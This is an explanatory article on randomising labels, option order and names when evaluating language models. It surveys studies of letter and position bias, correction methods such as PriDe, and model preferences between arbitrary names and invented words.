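# Randomising names in prompts when evaluating language models: what it removes and what it leaves

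## What randomising names means and what it is meant to prevent

Randomised naming is a method for testing language models. The evaluator assigns the names in a question at random each time the model receives it, so that over many runs no item gains from its name. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to choose between two plans for a city's buses. Plan A adds a night service and Plan B adds more buses at rush hour. The model chooses Plan A. The evaluator then swaps the two letters and changes nothing else, so the night service still comes first on the page but is now called Plan B. The model chooses Plan A again, which is now the rush-hour plan. Either the letter or chance decided the answer, but an evaluator who had asked only the first question would have recorded a preference for the night service.

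*Label bias* is a tendency to choose an item because of its label, and *position bias* is a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in the text.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A *prompt* is the text that a model receives, and a *trial* is one run of a prompt with one recorded answer. Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. The letter "A" on its own is usually a single token. To produce each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

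A setting called *temperature* governs how the scores become probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio between them, from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises "A" to 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, "A" approaches 100%, and at zero most software takes the most likely token. A slight bias towards one letter then produces the same answer on every trial, which is easy to mistake for a strong preference about buses.

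Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. The prompt may also contain *few-shot examples*, which are solved examples that come before the real question. These examples contain names too. If the right answer in all of them is "B", the model may be more likely to choose "B" for the real question.

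### Bias and noise

Noise is the part of an error that shrinks when an evaluator averages over repeated trials, and bias is the part that remains. Suppose the model would choose the night service half the time if the bus plans had no letters, and that the letter A raises this to 70%. Over *n* independent trials, the observed share scatters around 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is about 9 percentage points for 25 trials and 0.9 for 2,500. Adding trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 20-point effect of the letter.

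Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep and shallow biases in language models* that a model's repeated answer may persist or become much less common when the wording changes. They asked Olmo-3-7B-SFT, a small open model, to choose a random number 30 times at temperature 0.6, and it answered 42 in 73% of the trials. When they put the same request into 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, the share of 42 fell to 13%. But when they asked for a random popular butterfly, the model named the monarch in every direct trial and in 93% of the scenarios.

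Across 4,442 such requests and four models, an average of 53% drew a concentrated answer, meaning the same one in at least 20 of 30 trials. Only about a quarter of those answers stayed the same when the scenario changed. The commercial models, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had more concentrated answers than the two open ones. These were open questions with no options to label, so the figures do not measure label bias. They do show why an evaluator has to vary the suspected cause to learn whether an answer depends on the question or on how it was asked, since repeating one prompt thirty times cannot separate the two.

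Randomised naming varies which name each option gets from trial to trial. If each bus plan is labelled A in about half the trials, a model's preference for that letter helps both plans about equally, and any remaining effect behaves like noise. The model is still as biased as before, and any single answer may still depend on the letter. *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a way of placing the options in multiple-choice tests, reports preliminary experiments in which neither randomising the order of the options nor removing their labels eliminated the models' selection bias, the tendency to favour certain options whatever their content.

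### Three kinds of name

What a change of name ought to do to the answer depends on how much the name tells the model.

An *arbitrary label*, such as "A", "Option 2" or "Agent X", identifies an item without describing it. If swapping two such labels changes which item the model chooses, that change is an error. This is the easy case, although labels that look arbitrary may still carry meaning. "Option 1" suggests a ranking, and "A" suggests a school grade.

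A *descriptive name* shows what a thing is. Programmers call a variable "age" or "total_price" so that readers know what the number means. Whether a model should give the same answer after "total_price" is changed to "x7" depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing whether a model can trace the steps of a program expects the same answer, because a computer runs both versions identically. An evaluator testing how well a model cleans up a table of patient records might expect a worse one, because a competent reader can tell that 212 is a mistake in a column headed "age" but not in one headed "x7". Renaming the column removes useful information, so a lower score is not a sign of a fault in the model.

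*Named entities* are real people, companies, places or products that may have appeared in the model's training data. They bring in *prior knowledge*, which is what the model learned before it received the prompt. A test of how well a model reads a company's accounts should give the same result whichever company's name is at the top, but a test of what the model has learned about that company needs the real name. Familiar names affect people in the same way. Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain* describes an experiment at Baylor College of Medicine in which 67 volunteers chose Coke and Pepsi equally often when they tasted blind. When the researchers told them that one of the cups held Coke, the volunteers picked that cup about 75% of the time.

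First names only partly belong to this last group. "Mary" in a test question refers to nobody in particular, but it signals a gender and has other associations. Changing "Mary" to "James" should not affect a hiring decision, but evaluators often want to know whether it does. In that case, they must leave the two names in the prompt and randomise something else.

### Four operations

Four different procedures go under loose descriptions such as "shuffling" or "anonymising" the names.

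| Operation | What the evaluator changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling labels | Which item carries which label | The set of labels and the order of the items |
| Shuffling order | Where each item stands in the prompt | The items and the set of labels |
| Renaming | Each name, for a new one, wherever it occurs | The structure of the problem and its answer |
| Masking | A real name, for a placeholder such as "FIRM_1" | The rest of the text |

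The first two, letter and position, are the easiest to confuse, because multiple-choice options are usually lettered in order from A, so moving an option also changes its letter. *ZenGen* (2026), for instance, ran every question five times: once in each of the four rotations of the option order and once in a further random order. The rotations put the correct answer under each letter once. The fifth run repeats one of those letters, which leaves a small imbalance on each question, though this should even out over many questions. Averaging over these runs reduces the combined effect of letter and position but doesn't show how much each contributed.

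To separate them, an evaluator has to change one while keeping the other fixed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) does this for political survey questions with answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It uses four versions of each question: the original, one with the order of the answer texts reversed, one with the answer-key tokens reversed, and one with both reversed. The final score is an average over the probabilities from all four.

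Renaming replaces the names in a prompt with new ones, and the replacement has to be one-for-one. If an algebra problem about *x* and *y* becomes a problem about *k* and *m*, its solution is the same. But if both variables become *k*, or if an old *x* is left in the last line, the evaluator has written a different problem and can't use the model's new answer to test the effect of the names.

Masking deliberately removes information, for example by replacing a company's name with "FIRM_1" so that the model works from the text alone. The model may still recognise the company from the text, which is called *re-identification*. Placeholders such as "FIRM_1" and "FIRM_2" are arbitrary labels, and a model may favour one of them. An evaluator who masks two companies to compare them therefore also has to randomise which company gets which placeholder.

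### Origins in experiments with people

Pepsi ran into this difficulty in the 1970s. In the Pepsi Challenge, a public taste test that began in Texas in 1975, the company hid the brands and marked its own drink M and Coca-Cola Q. Most tasters preferred M. According to Mental Floss's *11 Classic Blind Taste Test Commercials*, Coca-Cola responded with an experiment in which the glasses marked M and Q both held Coke, and more people picked M. Time magazine reported Coca-Cola's newspaper advertisement about the result, headlined "The day Coca-Cola beat Coca-Cola". An advertiser's experiment is weak evidence. Also, in Mental Floss's description of Pepsi's test, people sipped M first and Q second, so a preference for the letter M would have produced the same result as a preference for the first sip.

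Food scientists have routines to prevent all of this. In *Small-to-Medium-Scale Sensory Evaluation of Horticultural Crops*, Campbell and Sims (2021) tell growers to give each sample a random three-digit number, to serve each product first to an equal number of tasters, and to keep brand names off the ballot. They recommend taking the numbers from a table or a generator, because numbers that people make up contain patterns. *The Role of Consumer Studies in Research*, an older paper from the cosmetics trade, advises against the codes A, X and 1. It recommends letters of similar visual appeal and cites a ranking of the alphabet by 100 college students to help choose them. It also reports that, in tests of powders, panelists more often opened a box at the bottom if its code letter could be read either way up, such as H or N. The finer grains had settled there, so those panelists judged a different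 sample of the powder.

Blinding and random assignment are much older than taste tests. In 1835 a "society of truth-loving men" in Nuremberg tested whether a homeopathic salt solution had any effect that plain snow water lacked. The newspaper owner George Löhner described the procedure in *Die homöopathischen Kochsalzversuche zu Nürnberg*. He numbered 100 vials, mixed them and put fifty on each of two tables. The vials on one table were filled with the solution and those on the other with water. He listed what each numbered vial held, sealed the list and gave it to a committee. The vials were mixed again before anyone took one home.

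Michael Stolberg reports in the James Lind Library's *Inventing the randomized double blind trial* that eight of the 50 participants who reported back had noticed something unusual, five after the solution and three after water. He adds that most of the participants seem to have opposed homeopathy and could have reported no effect whatever their vial contained. Any blind test has this limitation, because numbering the vials hides which treatment a person received but doesn't change their opinion of the treatment in general.

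*Counterbalancing*, the use of every arrangement equally often, comes from psychology. The glossary of McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines it as a way to spread practice effects, such as growing skill or boredom, evenly over the conditions of an experiment. The online lesson *Counterbalancing* shows that three conditions need only three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) for each condition to come first, second and third once. Drawing the order at random is simpler, but *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research* notes that this spreads the effects of position without balancing them, because chance may still put one condition first more often than another.

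The method is easier to use with language models than with people. A person who has judged the bus plans once remembers them, so their second judgement is not independent of the first. A model that starts each trial from a fresh prompt retains nothing from earlier trials. The evaluator can therefore test every arrangement on the same model without correcting for practice or boredom, and needs to balance only labels and positions.

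### Where evaluators use it

Multiple-choice tests are the most common case, and shuffling their options can measure a bias as well as dilute it. *CogBias* (2026) shuffles the options and counts how often a model picks the first one. With *k* options, a model unaffected by position would pick the first in 1/*k* of the trials, which averages 36.8% across the questions in that part of the test. A higher rate suggests a bias towards the top of the list.

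Survey and personality questions have no correct answer, so a bias can be mistaken for an opinion. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave personality questionnaires to GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period. They put the answer options in every possible order and took three answers for each order. Five options can be ordered in 120 ways, so each statement had 360 answers.

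Tests of social preference ask a model to choose between people. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school choosing a mathematics teacher from two candidates, "A: Mary" and "B: James". They put every such pair to the model in both orders, collect 25 answers to each prompt, and report the difference between the shares of answers choosing the woman and the man, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that always answered "A" would choose Mary in one order and James in the other, and would score 0. On one set of scenarios, each offering some advantage to a man or a woman, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.77 in favour of women, which a habit of answering "A" cannot explain. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because an indifferent model and one that chooses only by letter would both get it. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to check whether the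 model picks the same person in both orders.

The same precautions apply when a model acts as a judge and picks the better of two answers written by other models. A judge that favours the label "Response A" would reward whichever model's answer has that label. In games between several models, the players need labels such as "Agent X", and the moves need labels too. Evaluators may replace "cooperate" and "defect" with letters, because the words suggest which move is the decent one, and then have to shuffle which letter stands for which move. Reasoning benchmarks, which are collections of problems in mathematics, logic or code, need renaming instead. A model may have been trained on a published problem, so changing the names of its people and variables helps to show whether the model can solve the problem or has only memorised the original.

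## Bias towards option letters and positions

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator gives the model a question with lettered options, ends the prompt with a word such as "Answer:", and takes the letter with the highest next-token score as the model's answer. The score of "C" depends only partly on the text of the third option. The model may also favour "C" whatever the options are, favour whichever option comes third, or favour "C" because it was the right answer in every example earlier in the prompt.

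Suppose a letter's score is the sum of one amount for the text beside it and another for the letter itself. Scores are exponentiated to get probabilities, so the effects of the text and the letter on the odds multiply. If a bias towards the letter A adds 0.4 to its score at temperature 1, its odds against any other letter rise by a factor of about 1.5, whatever the question is about.

A bias towards an option letter changes the model's answer when the model is nearly undecided, but not when it strongly prefers another option. For example, a bias might multiply the odds of A over B by 1.5. If the content favours B by 20 to 1, the bias reduces this to about 13 to 1, and the model still picks B. If the content favours B by only 1.2 to 1, the model now favours A by 1.25 to 1.

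### Evidence from 20 models

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of questions, including MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question and 57 subjects. They moved the correct answer of every question to the same position and measured accuracy again. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on the original MMLU, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored lowest when every correct answer was D (60.9%) and highest when every correct answer was C (74.2%).

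Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Llama-30B trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 14 points on the original test but led it by 3 when all the correct answers were A.

Different models were biased towards different letters. An instruction-trained version of Falcon-40B did best when the correct answers were placed at D (69.1%) and worst when they were at A (38.3%). Even models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, differed in their bias. This counts against the simplest explanation, that models repeat whichever letter was most often correct in their training data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from an interaction between the data, model size and training settings.

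*Maya a1* (2026) describes a more direct way for position bias to arise in models that choose from a list instead of generating text. If the options always appear in their original order during training, and some positions hold the correct answer more often than others, the model can learn which positions those are.

### Letter or position

Since A normally comes first, a preference for A could be label bias or position bias. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the prompt in two ways. For each letter, they computed how often the model was right when that letter was correct, and they used the standard deviation of the four results as their measure of bias. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the original prompt, 5.1 when they scrambled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out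 its chosen option. They concluded that label bias, which they call token bias, was the main cause.

Two other models, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a pronounced bias when the options had no letters. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three tests, which suggests that label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

The second change, removing the letters, also changed the form of the answer, because the model could no longer reply with a letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, later varied the labels and the form of the answer separately, using questions made of random words, preceded by solved examples. The form of the answer had the larger effect, so some of the improvement that Zheng and colleagues credited to removing the letters may have come from making the model write out the answer.

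*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, found the opposite ranking of the two biases, "positional first and token-dependent second". It showed three models the options of 400 questions without the questions themselves, with the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The models could also identify some correct options from their wording alone, and reordering the options did not prevent this.

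*GYROval* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that researchers disagree about the direction of the bias but not its size. Evaluators who are unsure which bias a model has should vary both the letter and the position of each option.

Simpler remedies did little in the 2023 tests. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, their measure of bias rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Labelling the options with lower-case letters raised it to 6.8, and using numbers reduced it to 3.8.

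### Estimating the preference for a letter

If the influences of letter and content multiply, an evaluator can estimate the first and divide it out. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, starts from this equation:

P_observed(letter *i*) = P_prior(letter *i*) × P_content(option under letter *i*) / Z

The *prior* is the probability the model would give the letter if the options were equally good. The content term is the probability the model would give the option if the letters had no influence. Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1.

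With two options, one swap is enough to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the content. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 75% when A is the night bus service and 43% when A is the rush-hour plan. The odds of A are then 3 to 1 and 0.75 to 1. Swapping the plans inverts the content's effect on the odds, so multiplying the two odds cancels it. The product is 2.25, and its square root is 1.5, so the letter A is worth odds of 1.5 to 1, a prior of 60%. Dividing the first odds by 1.5 leaves 2 to 1 for the night service, or 67%.

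With *n* options, the evaluator rotates them through the letters, so that each option appears once under each letter, and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability:

P_prior(letter *i*) ∝ exp( (1/*n*) Σ_r log P_observed(letter *i* in rotation *r*) )

Over a full set of rotations, the content adds the same total to every letter, so its effect drops out when the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answers.

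Running every rotation of every question would multiply the number of runs by *n*. PriDe does this only for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages the priors it finds. It then runs each remaining question once and divides the letter probabilities by the average prior. For a test with four options, this takes 1.15 times as many runs as an ordinary test, compared with 4 times for rotating every question and 24 times for using every order. Averaged over the 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than either alternative when all three were limited to the same small amount of computation. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was typically already one of the model's two most likely choices. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

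The method assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the options' content or order. Priors from one subject worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The method also corrects for position bias, because the letters stay in their usual order while the options move.

Answers can still depend on labels, positions and format after such a correction. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a later system, AnyJev, which divides out a label prior and averages over all rotations on two tasks with 20 options each. The *flip rate*, the share of items whose answer changes when only a label, position or format changes, fell from 33% to 14% and 18%. Each question required 20 runs.

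PriDe also needs the probabilities of the letters, which many companies do not provide. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt. *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns nothing but text.

### Patterns in the solved examples

Few-shot examples are a third source of bias. Zheng and colleagues noticed that Llama-30B avoided option C when given no examples and favoured it when given five. To measure such effects separately from knowledge, Nowak and colleagues created NonsenseQA. It has 1,000 questions, each made of five to twenty random words, with four options of one to six random words. They marked one option as correct at random, so a model can't know the answer and should be right about 25% of the time.

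In one experiment, researchers placed five solved examples before each question and moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the question. If every example had the answer at C, so did the question. Some of the 13 models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. With the original random arrangement, all of them scored around 25%.

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not mention them but still consistently scored above 50%. Following the pattern is a sensible way to guess when a question is meaningless, but it leads the evaluator to record correct answers that aren't based on knowledge.

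This is direct evidence for shuffling because the questions have no content. On a real test, a high score could come from knowledge, the pattern or both. Here, everything above 25% comes from the arrangement, and randomising it brought scores down to 25%. The models may well have kept searching for patterns, but patterns in the examples no longer predicted the answer. The fall does not show that the models became less biased, because any guessing rule is right a quarter of the time when the correct position is random.

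Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that examples can also produce a bias on real questions. They moved the correct answers in MMLU to each position in turn and kept the examples fixed. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points without examples and 56.9 points with five. The gap also grew for the larger Qwen3-30B, from 8.6 to 19.8 points, but it fell for Qwen3-32B, from 7.8 to 3.4.

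### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak and colleagues propose labelling every option with a dash, so that the model has no letters to favour. The model writes out the text of its choice in full, and a small second model selects the option closest in meaning to that text. The evaluator needs only one run per question and no access to probabilities.

They tested the format on five sets of real questions, moving the correct answer to each position and measuring how much accuracy varied. On average, the variance was 0.33 times its value with letters. The standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points, fell by a little over 40%.

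The results behind this average vary widely. The variance fell to 0.11 of its earlier value on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, but only to 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. In four of the five tests, Nowak and colleagues also moved the correct answers in the examples, so part of the improvement came from weakening a pattern they had created. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they moved only the answers to the test questions, and the variance fell by about half. That result is a better guide to what an evaluator would gain on an ordinary test.

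In a timing test, the open model Gemma-3-12B took 3% longer with this format than with the usual one, and accuracy across the models fell only slightly. But the results now depend on the model following instructions and on the second model matching the texts correctly. On MMLU-Pro, most of the models gave their answer in the requested form over 95% of the time, but two DeepSeek models did so only 73% and 84% of the time.

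Dashes also leave the order of the options unchanged. On NonsenseQA with aligned answers, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% in the new format, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B remained well above that level. An evaluator who uses dashes therefore still has to shuffle the options.

### How large the bias is now

Li and colleagues measured the bias in models ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position on MMLU, with extended thinking switched off. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

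| Model | Direct answer | Five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning and five examples | Reasoning, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

In English, the gaps for the two largest models are all below 10 points. However, the best format for one model may be a poor one for another. Asking for reasoning greatly reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap but had no effect on GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese but 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, so an evaluator can't assume that a result in English holds in another language.

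The smallest gaps may be noise, because the best of four scores is nearly always higher than the worst, even for an unbiased model. The tests in other languages used only 1,425 questions for each position, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 2 points. The gap of 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Chinese could be due to chance, but the gap of 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 is too large for chance to explain.

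The bias appears to have become negligible on some tests, such as the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American entrance examination for law schools. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) described position bias as a significant limitation on GPT-3.5's ability to answer LSAT questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, later gave eight reasoning models 1,037 LSAT questions, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one. The corresponding scores were 97.9% and 98.0% for Claude Opus 4, and 98.6% and 98.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

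Ku also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. This is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference. The three models met this standard on the whole test and on each of its two sections. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B met it on only some of these comparisons, and two small models met it on none.

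Similar total scores are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that always answered "A" would get about a fifth of the questions right in both versions if the correct answers were spread evenly over the five letters. The results for individual questions are more informative. Only 5 of GPT-5's 1,037 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after shuffling, and none of the models chose some letters significantly more often than others.

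For the two small models, between 25% and 30% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in nearly equal numbers. Ku attributes this to randomness. A separate experiment supports this explanation. He asked each question five times without shuffling, and these models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of the questions. An evaluator who sees answers change after a shuffle should therefore also repeat the original order, to find out how many would have changed anyway.

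*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) splits a common measure of option bias into two parts, flip rate and skew, and *Bits or permutations?* (2026) explains the arithmetic. If every option appears in every position equally often, the spread in how often the model picks each letter equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew, which is the same spread measured only on the questions whose answers changed. The split distinguishes a model that often guesses at random, which has a high flip rate and little skew, from one that picks A whenever it is unsure, which has a high skew.

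High accuracy can hide a bias too. *Bits or permutations?* also reports an experiment by Tamba that used every possible order of the options and detected position bias only in models that got roughly 60% to 95% of the questions right. This fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, since a model that gives one option a high probability on nearly every question has few close questions where the letter could change its answer. The LSAT results show that order hardly affects the best models' answers to questions that are easy for them, but it may affect their answers to harder ones.

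### Whether reasoning removes the bias

Li and colleagues tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with thinking switched on, so that they generated a long chain of reasoning before answering. Thinking reduced the position bias of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 1.5 points in English without thinking, so there was little bias to remove. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias", but two models from one company are a narrow basis for such a general claim.

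On questions without a correct answer, reasoning instead strengthened position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models make economic choices and estimated how strongly position affected them, with zero meaning no effect. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimate for Llama 3.1 rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and those for Ministral 3 and Gemma 2 roughly tripled or more. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the other direction. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the models used their reasoning to justify the choice they already favoured because of its position.

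*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested a wider set of cognitive biases and found no reliable benefit from longer reasoning. The reasoning models had thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens, and no model's bias reliably declined as it used more tokens.

A small bias also remains in a much larger sample of decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which presents models with international crises, Claude picked the first of five options in 22.1% of 29,580 answers about escalation, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The benchmark puts the options in a new random order for every run, so the preference averages out.

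### Comparing two research designs

Order matters far more when a model has to compare two long texts. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experimental designs from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw. A typical design was about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed about 2% of the text. The model had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs, once with the original first and once with the flawed version first.

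Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of the individual comparisons but chose the original in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. A pair that the model got right in only one order counts as half in the first figure and nothing in the second, so the 23-point difference means that its choice depended on the order in about 46% of the pairs. The strongest models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, were right in 86% to 88% of the individual comparisons and in both orders for 78% to 79% of the pairs, so their choices depended on the order in roughly 17% of the pairs.

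Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some of the models had solved in both orders, so the remaining pairs are harder than average and probably show more inconsistency. They also asked each model only once in each order, so some of the changes are due to chance. But when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first, which chance can't explain.

The models were not simply picking the first design without reading. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could recognise the flaw but did not reject the design for it when the order changed. In one example, a model called excluding failed cases from a calculation a red flag in one order, but in the other order praised it for isolating the effect under study.

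Every model with adjustable reasoning effort chose the original in both orders more often when it used more tokens, although the gains became smaller at the higher settings. However, several models reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original came second, even on pairs that they got right in both orders. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models tend to reflect at excessive length when their reasoning conflicts with a first guess. Similarly, a model that reads the flawed design first may initially favour it and then need more reasoning to overcome that preference. If so, the bias causes the long reasoning on these pairs rather than resulting from it.

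Several differences between the tasks could explain why order has so little effect on the LSAT and so much here. A model can often work out the answer to an LSAT question from the passage and then look for it among the options, so their order hardly matters. Here it has to read both designs to decide which is sounder, and its reading of the first may influence its reading of the second. The designs are also nearly identical, so a small preference for the first can decide the choice.

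The question is also vaguer, because "more methodologically sound" doesn't specify which weaknesses matter most. On 896 of the harder pairs, Ebadian and colleagues told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw and asked them to find it. Both models then chose correctly in both orders more often, and improved further when the prompt named the type of flaw.

An evaluator can avoid order effects by showing the model one design at a time and asking for a score from 0 to 100. But when Ebadian and colleagues tried this, every model's accuracy fell, by between 4 and 19 points. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, scoring the original higher in 68.8% of the pairs. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell the least, as one would expect, since its comparisons had depended most on the order.

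## Preferences between names that mean nothing

Models are biased towards letters such as A. Replacing the letters with another pair of labels, such as two invented names, and using that pair in every trial would solve this only if the model had no preference between the two. Researchers have found preferences among numbers, first names, invented words and random codes, and a model that shows no preference between two labels in one prompt may show one in another.

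### Numbers, baby names and invented cities

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between items when neither choice was right or wrong. They used 200 numbers below 1,000, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names in the 2020 US census, and 199 fictional city names written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within each set they formed about 200 pairs, with every item in two of them. They showed each pair in both orders with each of 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Each model therefore made about 20,000 comparisons per set (200 × 2 × 50).

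For each feature of the items, they calculated a win rate, the share of comparisons won by the item that had the feature or had more of it. A feature with no influence would have a win rate of about 50%.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Name starts with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
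| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| Name has more soft-sounding letters | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Name shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

A win rate of 76% means odds of about 3 to 1. Blumer and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.1 in three models and the rates barely changed, so random sampling does not explain the preferences.

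Some of the smaller figures may be due to the choice of pairs. To check this, the researchers ranked the names at random and let the higher-ranked name win every comparison. One of these rankings gave names with more soft-sounding letters a win rate of 58%, although sound played no part in the ranking. The evidence that the models prefer soft letters is therefore weaker than the evidence that they prefer recent names, although the preference for soft letters also appeared with the names of invented cities, at 57% to 61%.

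Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have weaker preferences between names than the other models do, but this is partly because of its position bias. Choices based on position alone average out to a 50% win rate over the two orders. Haiku chose the first name 82% of the time, so a feature on which every pair differed could have a win rate of at most about 68%. Its 65% win rate for recent names is close to that limit.

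The features also overlap, because a name that is common among recent babies may start with a vowel as well. Blumer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate their effects. An evaluator who draws names at random doesn't need to know which feature caused a preference, but one who wants to design a neutral pair has to find and match every feature that matters. Which features matter depends on the kind of name. Length made little difference for first names, but longer city names won only 39% to 43% of their comparisons.

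These win rates probably overstate how much the same names would affect a choice when used as labels. The models had only the names to compare, whereas a model choosing between two bus plans can also compare the plans. As with the letter A, a preference for a name should matter most when the plans are about equally good.

### How the wording changes a preference

The 50 wordings all asked for the same thing, but they changed the strength of many preferences and sometimes reversed them. When asked "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the name that came first alphabetically, which is a reasonable reading of "put first". The wording "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also sometimes gave unusual results, for no obvious reason.

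A statistical test detected an effect of wording in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and item set. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash's choices between numbers and between first names. The wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in the results, and most of the rest was noise.

An evaluator therefore can't assume that two names that are equal in one prompt will be equal in another. The surrounding text matters too, sometimes far more than the wording of the question. Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, an independent study from May 2026, asked 42 models to choose between ordinary words in both orders. The models chose "sweet" over "bitter" about 90% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence about coffee served without milk, they chose "bitter" in almost every trial.

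The study found one even split, between "triangle" and "oval", over 808 trials. But this is an average over 42 models, so some may have favoured "triangle" and others "oval". Word frequency in English explained only about 5% of the variation between pairs, so choosing two equally common words would not make them neutral.

### Why invented words carry associations

Words such as "sweet" have meanings, so a preference between them is not surprising. An invented word has no definition, but its letters may still suggest a meaning. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* with 4,420 pairs of invented words that differed in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", covering 220 contrasts between two letters.

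GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated each word on nine scales, including size, brightness, speed and weight. They tended to rate words with an *i* as small, bright, fast and light, and words with an *o* as large, dark and heavy. Of the 220 contrasts, 218 made a significant difference on at least one scale.

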